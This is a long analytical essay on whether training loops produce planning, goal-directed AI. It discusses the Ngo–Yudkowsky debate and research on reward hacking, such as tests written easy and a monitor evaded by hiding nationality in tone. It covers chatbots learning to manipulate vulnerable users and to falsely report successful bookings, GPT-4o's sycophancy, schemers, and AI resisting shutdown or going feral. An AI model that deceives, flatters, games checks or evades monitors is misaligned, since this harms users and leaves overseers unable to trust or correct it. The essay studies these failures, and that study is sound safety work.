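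On memory, Yudkowsky mentioned the language model Transformer-XL. He recalled that it had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and could then handle about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, while Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him at all.

The car comparison is circular. A car's colour doesn't affect how anyone drives it, but Ngo was asking whether science and seizing power differ in ways that matter. The human case is better evidence, but it is a single case, and Ngo had already given reasons to think that people are unusual.

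### A search with nobody searching

Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger lies in a search being strong, whatever carries it out. Fourteen years earlier, Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, had imagined the outcome pump, the mindless device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads leads to a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times for every time it comes up heads. In general,

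chance that the user sees a future ∝ its ordinary chance × (1 − its chance of a reset)

In Yudkowsky's story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain if he presses it, but a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it.

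The pump can stop the user from pressing the button without any desire to protect itself. It resets the futures in which he presses the button, and in some of the futures that remain, he can't press it. Yudkowsky used the same idea in 2021, when he suggested imagining an AI that maximises paperclips as a faulty time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, a strong enough search could find that fact about the world without any malice.

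The essay, however, is about how complicated human values are, and its example isn't an AI, as Yudkowsky explains in a note added in 2024. The user wanted his mother alive, well and not traumatised, but asked only for her to be farther away. Each exception he might add, such as a ban on explosions, would still allow other disasters, and in one of Yudkowsky's variations she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

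How badly the wish goes also depends on how much the user demands. Suppose that firefighters would ordinarily bring the mother out one time in 100, to a point 20 metres from the centre, and that an explosion would throw her 100 metres one time in a million. If the user asks only that she be outside, rescue by the firefighters is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. Suppose instead that a future's chance of escaping a reset rises tenfold with every 10 metres between her and the centre. The extra 80 metres then multiplies the explosion's odds relative to rescue by 100 million, making it 10,000 times as likely. A modest demand is therefore usually met in the most ordinary way, and freakish ways become more likely as the demand grows more extreme. This supports Yudkowsky's claim about strong searches, but it is also consistent with Ngo's hope that weaker ones could be useful and fairly safe.

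### The cat and the plan

Ngo asked Yudkowsky where such a search takes place in an animal, and they discussed the example of a cat. Cats catch mice in many different surroundings, although they don't obviously compare imagined plans as people do. Yudkowsky argued that evolution and reward had done the searching beforehand. When a cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and it later uses the changed responses. These responses all tend towards catching mice because past results shaped them. Someone who inspected the cat's neurons one by one might therefore not find a goal.

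Soares summarised this as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition." Consequentialism here means selecting actions for their results, not the moral theory. Soares imagined receiving a plan for founding a company that would succeed almost every time someone followed it. The plan would have to include ways of getting back on course after the many setbacks and rivals it might meet. Soares found such a plan alarming regardless of who or what wrote it, because a plan this effective could be aimed at any target.

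He compared effective plans to lasers, whose light waves reinforce each other. The parts of a bad plan work against each other, as when someone trades five oranges for two apples and then the apples for four oranges. To reach a distant target, a plan must also correct for whatever would disrupt or redirect it. Shutting an AI down would disrupt its plan, and changing its goals would redirect it, so by default a strong plan would correct for these too. Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that people were asking for something unnatural, a plan that overcomes almost every obstacle but lets its makers interfere.

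That conclusion applies more strongly to some error-correcting systems than to others. A thermostat compensates for an open window but does nothing about a person who unplugs it. Ashby's homeostat coped with reversed connections and tied magnets, but would have done nothing to stop anyone from switching it off. Systems without a model correct for disturbances that affect what they sense while running, or that resemble the disturbances that shaped them. A planner can treat a shutdown as an obstacle even if nobody has ever tried to shut it down, because its model can include the off switch. Soares's inference is therefore much stronger for plans that come from a general method of dealing with obstacles than for a collection of learned responses like the cat's.

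A commenter raised another problem with Soares's description of plans that "funnel" history into a narrow band. History happens only once, so the other courses it might have taken exist only in somebody's model. If that model is an observer's, almost anything that reliably reaches one result from many starting points counts as funnelling history, much as it would count as an optimising system under Flint's definition. If the model is the system's own, the system has to be a planner. The commenter took MIRI to be claiming that anything good at funnelling history must be a planner, and offered fires and black holes as counterexamples, although nobody can give either a new target.

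Yudkowsky compared the puzzle to entropy, since physicists say that a gas has high entropy even though it is in only one exact state. He advised the commenter to put planners aside and think first about the work, then about the engine that does it. But a definition that covers only results doesn't settle whether a system without a model could get those results in situations that it and its ancestors had never met.

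### Solving a problem and acting on the solution

Ngo divided consequentialism into two parts, skill at solving problems and the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. He described a hypothetical AI that has only the skill. It receives an imagined situation and a goal, and writes the best plan for reaching that goal. It has to reason about consequences, but it doesn't choose its words to make anything happen.

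Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was conceivable and might be somewhat safer. But he said that anyone could describe the real situation to it as an imagined one, and a single line of code could make a computer carry out its plans. He also doubted that training on imagined situations would produce a system that cared only about those, since natural selection for reproduction hadn't produced people who care only about reproduction.

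Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if the problem were to design molecular machines, an AI that spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal. He said it would be safe only if it never had time to complete such a thought.

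Ngo's distinction is sound, but it is less useful for safety now that developers routinely run language models in loops that carry out the steps the models write, check the results and prompt the models for the next step. An AI that is not disposed to act on its plans may still be part of a system that acts on them.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue with John Wentworth, restates MIRI's argument without mentioning an agent at first. It starts with a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. According to Wentworth's character, most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that would harm people, because a plan that respects human values has to meet many extra conditions. It is hard to find even one plan that both works and is harmless, though someone who asks an AI for 100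 plans may expect half of them to be reasonable.

A reply, apparently by Ngo, replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time. It is clearly wrong about chess, because chess programs win without seizing anything, but it might be right about the galaxy. So the argument alone doesn't show whether curing cancer is more like playing chess or taking over the galaxy. People were bad enough at chess for a narrow program to beat them, and they may be just as bad at medical research.

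Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. This sounds right, but it doesn't specify how hard a task must be to be dangerous, as someone pointed out in reply. In a further comment, someone imagined an AI designed to maximise its chance of beating a grandmaster. The AI advises its user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises someone knows about his affair and loses on purpose. A chess program never does this because its search covers only moves on the board. That limit is easy to set in chess, where programmers can describe every legal move, but much harder to set in medicine.

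The dialogue's claim about "most plans" also depends on which plans an AI is likely to produce. A language model that has learned from human writing starts from plans that people might write, rather than picking at random from all the plans that would work. The outcome pump similarly starts from the ordinary course of events. Training the model to produce increasingly effective plans then has the same effect as raising the reward for distance.

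### Too weak to destroy or to save

Yudkowsky and Soares largely accepted that an AI with little abstract reasoning would be safe. Soares thought GPT-3 worked by memorising "zillions of shallow patterns", and he didn't expect AI of that kind to kill people or to save them. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics, and no smarter overall than a rather stupid person, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one as smart as Einstein.

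They objected that a system this weak wouldn't help enough. Yudkowsky expected that once a few groups could build dangerous AI, everyone else could too within three months to two years. He thought somebody would therefore have to use an early system for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building it. His example, which he said he didn't plan to carry out, was to release tiny machines that melt the specialised chips on which AI runs.

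Ngo thought that weaker systems could do more than this. He noted that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so a system that isn't very general might still achieve a lot with help. Yudkowsky himself thought one of the more plausible "miracles" was that shallow patterns might add up to a system that designs molecular machines without ever learning about the people around it. Soares admitted that shallow systems had already got further than he expected.

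Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed partly about whether safe systems would be enough, which depends on politics as well as on how minds work. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about pivotal acts and still agree with Ngo that a particular shallow system is safe to run.

### What does a failed attempt cost?

The biggest weakness of the comparison with the outcome pump is that it ignores the consequences of failed attempts. The pump can discard a billion futures with no effect on the world, because they never happen. Natural selection and trial-and-error learners have to go through every failure, and people can notice the failures and respond.

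A commenter on the exchange quotes a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky made a similar point. A squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring months later, after digesting it, storing fat, surviving the winter and mating. No squirrel could learn to like nuts from this result, because it comes too late. Chimpanzees can plan a few steps ahead. In experiments from 1970, they chose between two keys, one of which opened the first of five transparent boxes. Each box held the key to the next, and the last held food. To choose correctly, a chimpanzee had to work backwards from the food, without trying every box.

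In a comment added after the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky mocked a result he expected researchers to announce. They would train a system that learns only from situations it has already been in, never let it learn from being shut down, find that it doesn't avoid shutdown, and think they had solved the problem. He was right that this would reveal little about planners. But he didn't dispute that such a system would let people shut it down, which is an advantage for anyone who can make do with one.

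Weak abstract reasoning offers the most protection when an AI cannot practise a takeover. If only a complete takeover is rewarded, a trial-and-error learner has nothing to learn from until one succeeds. Suppose each attempt, perhaps made by accident, has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and people notice half of the failures and stop the system responsible. A single system then has about a two-in-a-million chance of succeeding before people stop it.

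Running many copies of the AI can remove this protection. If a million copies make independent attempts and people stop only the copies they catch, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If people instead stop every copy as soon as they notice one failure, the chance returns to about two in a million, unless many copies act before anyone can respond. Copies of the same AI also tend to fail in the same ways, so a million of their attempts may be much less likely to produce a success than a million independent ones.

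Responding with more training is riskier than stopping. Training penalises the failures people notice, so it can favour behaviour they don't notice, as Ofria's test did with his self-copying programs.

Rewards for partial success can also weaken the protection. Getting into another computer, earning money, talking someone into approving a request and covering up a failed test can each help an AI complete ordinary tasks. A training loop that rewards completed tasks could strengthen all of these skills even if the AI never practises a takeover. The AI still might not combine them in the right order. The megaplate gave bacteria a path of small steps, but ordinary office work may not provide such a path to a takeover.

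The most serious gap is generalisation, where a skill learned on one task works on another that nobody practised. Yudkowsky's example was the path from handaxes to nuclear power. People built nuclear power stations by reasoning abstractly about atoms, so the example shows a process that doesn't model the world producing a planner, as reward training appears to have done with the Sokoban network. It doesn't show a shallow system doing something unprecedented. The example is therefore a good reason not to trust an AI merely because its training loop has no foresight, but it is much weaker evidence against trusting an AI that has been shown to lack foresight and general concepts itself.

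### How shallow are current systems?

Ngo's forgetful agent could work for hours or days but not for weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

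Sixteen hours is two working days, so on this measure the best systems of early 2026 were not far from the agent that Ngo described. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. If the 16-hour figure grew at the same rate, it would reach a 40-hour working week in a little over five months and a working month in about 14.

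That is an extrapolation beyond what METR can measure. Time horizons also don't directly measure how long an agent keeps to its purpose, since an AI may take one hour to finish a task that takes a person sixteen. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where success is easy to check. Even so, the trend is evidence against the idea that training will not produce long-term coherence. Ngo's agent lacked this coherence because nobody rewarded the agent for it, but customers want AI systems that can finish long jobs, so developers have a strong reason to reward it.

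ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring abstract reasoning. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

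*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the test in the same way. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps in view as it works. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

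Even the lower score makes it hard to say that the best current systems have little abstract reasoning. The gap between the scores also matters for Ngo's argument, because changing the software around the model added 37 percentage points. A weakness in a trained network, such as poor memory over long tasks, may therefore give little protection if other people can make up for it with outside software.

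Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He suspected that adding more layers to networks like GPT-3 would never be enough to produce "GPT-6 which is a true AGI", an AI with general abilities like a person's. One reason was that nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply, as they could with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He expected that people would be able to do this with the first really dangerous systems. Something similar is now possible with language models. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have used rewards to train models to reason at length before they answer, and the models generally do better when they have more time to reason.

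If reward training counts as an addition to size, Yudkowsky was therefore right that size alone would not be enough. He was less right to expect the most capable systems to look very different from the GPT series, though he had said he might be wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

A system might do well on many tests with only a very large stock of shallow patterns, so high scores don't show how it gets its answers. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a rough way to find out is to give the system problems slightly different from those in its training and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that a model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but he had already seen from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, that the two skills were close together. ARC-AGI-3 is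 a more demanding version of this test, and the best models went from failing almost completely to scoring more than 60% in about six months.

Smaller and more specialised systems may still be as shallow as the ones Ngo had in mind. Developers who want this kind of safety in a leading model would now have to aim for it deliberately. Yudkowsky described one way to try: limit how much of the past an AI can take into account, raise the limit slowly and never set it higher than the task requires. He didn't think this would make a powerful system safe, because traces of earlier events could still reach the AI through the information it was allowed to see.

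## What have trial-and-error training loops brought about that nobody planned?

Developers can try to keep an AI from giving something up now for a later gain by rewarding each action only for its immediate result. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that systems trained this way can still learn to do this if an outer loop keeps selecting the best of them.

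A training loop doesn't forecast anything about the world, but the system it produces may be able to plan, as the Sokoban network apparently can. A result that no person planned could therefore come from the system's foresight or from no foresight at all.

### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs it half a point immediately but adds a full point to its next round:

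| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, whatever the previous move was. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore always defect, which earns −½ per round, while always cooperating earns 0. Krueger and colleagues wanted learners to defect, because this would show that they ignore their influence on their own future circumstances. A learner failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

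Each learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Ordinary training, with no outer loop, almost always produced defectors. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes how fast each one learns. Large populations often came to cooperate, and cooperation was also more common when the outer loop replaced learners more often.

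The inner training pushes every learner towards defecting, but some start out more cooperative than others. When the outer loop compares scores, a habitual cooperator has usually just received the point from its previous move, so it outscores a habitual defector and the loop copies it. A player with foresight could have worked out that cooperating leads to higher scores, but here cooperation spreads without foresight. The loop only ranks scores, and each learner is a single number, which is too little to hold a model of its future.

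Cooperation spread even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, probably because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before. A Q-learner can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. With its discount set to zero, so that only immediate rewards counted, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its stored values are averages over its own experience. While it mostly defects, defecting earns −½, and while it mostly cooperates, cooperating earns 0. The stored value of cooperating can therefore be as high as that of defecting, although defecting always brings a higher immediate reward.

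In another test, the learner made predictions instead of moves and received no rewards. It had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average, so its best guess for both was zero. If it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. Such a guess immediately raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25. With a large population, the outer loop again often favoured learners that made such guesses. So a system that is only supposed to predict can also change what it has to predict.

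Krueger and colleagues tried the same comparison in a toy news site. A small network predicted what each visitor would click and chose the type of article at the top of the page. Seeing an article increased a visitor's interest in that topic, and visitors who found the top article dull became less likely to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its visitors more predictable. The researchers measured how far the interests of each type of visitor had shifted from their starting point. They also measured changes in the mix of visitors, using the same kind of formula that Hledík and colleagues used to compare populations with and without selection.

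Population-based training made the network more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of reader was usually left. The researchers had built the site so that some drift would happen under any training, so the relevant evidence is how drift under population-based training differed from drift under ordinary training. At accuracies above 60%, networks from population-based training caused more drift than ordinary ones of equal accuracy, but at low accuracies they caused less.

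Context swapping, the remedy tested, moves each learner to another copy of its environment after every step. In the cooperation game, the point from cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperators lose their advantage. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every round. Context swapping didn't work well on the toy news site, the case most like a real product.

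### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also improve its score by influencing the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the chatbot held new conversations, and training then made the best-rated answers more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

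In a therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that supported it, so the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. In a booking setting, it tried to buy a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether they should try something harmful, and to agree strongly with their political views, however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

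Most real users would object to a therapist who recommended drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such answers. The chatbot learned to encourage those users to take drugs and to give everyone else sensible advice.

Even so small a group is enough, because a chatbot scores highest by treating that group differently. Suppose that encouragement scores +1 with 2% of users and −1 with the rest, and that sensible advice does the reverse. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages averages −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart averages 1, and 98% of its users never see anything wrong. In the experiments, the chatbot told them apart by the background information that came with each conversation, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.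 The result held even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

The training loop needed no foresight to produce this. In the therapy setting, each conversation contained a single answer, so the rating came immediately. The chatbot had to recognise susceptible users, but it didn't have to predict how its answer would affect them. A stored link between a type of user and a type of answer would have been enough, as it would for a Q-learner. The advice setting comes closer to requiring foresight, because the chatbot's answer affected what the user did, and the result affected later ratings. Even there, training can strengthen answers that came before good ratings without any representation of how they led to those ratings.

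It is harder to say whether the chatbot had foresight. It had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could probably have predicted many people's reactions. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, usually for their supposed good. This is weak evidence of planning, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. Training had also distorted the reasoning, so that the chatbot justified whatever had earned a high rating, even if it had to misread what the user had written.

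The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Another remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter detected less reliably. Ofria's test had much the same effect on his self-copying programs. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the chatbot's new habits, and showed no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

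These results all came from experiments with simulated users, in settings the researchers chose because they expected trouble. They admit that the advice setting was unrealistic, since users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. But the same behaviors also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion weights. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

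### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

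The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. Users' immediate approval had therefore helped to shape the model in training and then to get it released, and a test based on that approval is unlikely to catch a fault that people enjoy.

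Flattery doesn't require foresight, because a compliment can earn a thumbs-up immediately. GPT-4o could presumably predict how people react to praise, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned to win them over. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong, since a habit of agreeing would look the same. OpenAI itself failed to anticipate the outcome. Its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but had no test for it that could stop a release.

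OpenAI said in its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But rewarding a model for keeping people satisfied over months may also favour a model that changes them so that they are easier to satisfy, as happened to the readers of the toy news site.

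### Can the overseer supply the foresight?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose nearly the opposite. Their method keeps the reward short-term and asks an overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, to judge how useful each action will be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, such as Q-learning, adds expected later rewards to the present one. MONA puts the overseer's approval in their place:

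value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action without seeing what it led to. Training then rewards the system for steps that look promising to the overseer, and later successes don't count in favour of earlier steps. The overseer's forecast takes the place of the real results used in trial and error.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. It applies to hacks that need at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings.

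In the programming setting, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the rewards were the same, but the reward for passing no longer affected how the model wrote the tests. Its programs scored lower on its own tests but much higher on a hidden set of good tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

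In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model soon scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model was conveying nationality through its tone. It praised the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an English applicant with the same figures had very little to spare.

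To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality. The ordinary model then did much worse, while the MONA model did about as well as before. The MONA model had scored roughly as high as possible without using nationality. The ordinary model's code could have developed without a plan. Slight differences in tone that happened to match nationality would have led to more correct decisions, and training could have strengthened both the differences and the decisions based on them.

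The last setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The researchers calculated the agent's behaviour from the rules of the game, so the agent had foresight, and they could set how many steps ahead it looked. When it looked one step ahead and approval was accurate, it pushed in a single box. When it looked far enough ahead, it blocked the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed at all, but even with very inaccurate approval it succeeded without cheating at some horizons.

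The protection depends on keeping real results out of the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the copy's success determined the approval. The hidden code came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues describe ways to construct approval that range from an overseer's own prediction to a full replay of what happened. A full replay would recreate ordinary training.

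MONA also loses some of the benefits of trial and error, because a system trained with it will rarely learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of that move beforehand, and an engineer would not have approved of the unconnected cells in Thompson's evolved circuit.

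MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. It could not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, because users reward a flattering answer directly with a thumbs-up. A system can also try to deceive the overseer about its current action. MONA limits the horizon of the training loop but not the system's own foresight, so a model that has acquired long-term goals in some other way may still plan to achieve them.

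For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring instead of MONA. But they warned against training on a weak monitor's verdicts, which they compared to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. The behaviour the monitor misses survives, as in the loan experiment and the filtered booking conversations.

Later evidence adds little so far. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath, an independent researcher, examined data that the original team had released from a neural-network version of the camera game. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and completed the task properly 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from classifiers that had to learn what good behaviour looks like. The best of the resulting agents didn't cheat either,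 but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has hardly learned to push one box has had little chance to learn to block a camera, so the absence of cheating is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also attributes the poor performance to insufficient training and calls the experiments a pilot.

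### Motives that cause their own selection

Cooperators spread in the population because cooperating raised the score by which the outer loop selected them. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, apply similar reasoning to the motives of AI systems. They treat a system's behaviour as the combined result of many internal patterns, including motives, that gain or lose influence during training. In their model, a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it.

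Several kinds of motive meet this condition. A system might want reward, or something close to it, such as passing tests. It might instead behave well in training because being selected would let it get something else it wants, such as power after its release. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a system a schemer. Or it might have a mix of narrow urges, none related to reward, that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All of these systems could get the same score, so developers can't tell from the score which kind they have trained.

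A scheming model needs foresight, because it has to understand its own training and predict that good behaviour will get it released. A model with a jumble of urges, which could include a habit of flattery, needs no such understanding. The training loop can produce either kind of model without any foresight.

The model also explains why training may favor a motive other than the one developers intended. Suppose one motive makes a programming assistant write what its user needs, another makes it pass the tests, and the tests are wrong 2% of the time. If motives compete as variants do under natural selection, with reward as their fitness, the odds of the intended motive fall by 2% each round, to about 13% of their starting value after 100 rounds.

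But motives inside a network may not compete this neatly, since gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. Selection also doesn't favour one motive over another when both lead to the same behaviour. As Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge, the outcome then depends on which motives are likely to arise, much as evolution depends on which mutations occur. Their model is therefore more useful for identifying which motives could survive a given kind of training than for predicting which one will.

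### Are AI systems breeding or evolving?

Selection continues after training, because companies choose which models to release and develop further, and customers choose which to use. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition will favour selfish AI. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*. In their summary, Hendrycks first argues that AI development already meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because AI models vary, the successful ones get copied and developed further, and new models take over features of old ones.

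Natural selection usually produces organisms that put their own survival and reproduction first. Hendrycks expects the same of AI. He argues that companies and governments that hand more decisions to effective AI systems will beat their rivals, and that the most effective systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, so selection has made most breeds friendly and obedient. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection can be expected to produce selfishness, but when people decide which individuals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want. They can want something dangerous, as breeders of fighting dogs did and as armies might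 with AI weapons.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. AI development also differs from typical natural selection because engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competing models, which mixes the lines of descent.

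Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves companies little choice about what kind of AI they develop. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses, and that nobody fully understands how large networks work. But they say that breeders managed without understanding genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

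The comparison with aviation is less reassuring than it seems, because everyone can see that a plane has crashed, while the people who tried OpenAI's flattering model mostly liked it. Competition for customers makes a product safer only in ways that customers, regulators or courts can notice. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who train on ratings can likewise select only for what the ratings reflect.

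Hendrycks's opponents argue that an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair objection to an evolutionary account of selfishness. However, selection can also favour deceptive behaviour in a system that isn't selfish. The chatbot lied about bookings because lying got better ratings, and it didn't need a wish to survive. Domestication can therefore fail without producing the kind of creature that Hendrycks fears. His opponents are right that nobody has shown that ordinary market competition would produce one.

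In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, Boudry (2025) adds that domestication is never complete. Dogs still bite and frightened cattle still struggle, because breeders started with wild animals that already had an instinct to survive. AI has no such ancestor, which should make its developers' task easier. But language models learn from the writing of people who have that instinct, so they may pick up some of the habits that come with it.

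Both sides agree that if highly capable AI systems copied themselves without supervision, passed variations on to their copies, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection would favour the systems that were best at keeping themselves running and obtaining resources. These systems would tend to resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be a grave danger. The first copies wouldn't have to be selfish, and nobody would have to foresee the outcome, because a system that copied itself slightly more successfully than the others would spread, for the same reason that citrate-users spread in Lenski's flask.

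Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would last long even then, because AI systems with enough foresight could choose which changes to make to their successors. This would remove Boudry and Friederich's reason for expecting selfish AI, but it wouldn't return control to people. Boudry says working on the paper led him to take evolutionary dangers more seriously and Friederich to take them less seriously, though Friederich still worries that AI could cause a disaster in other ways.
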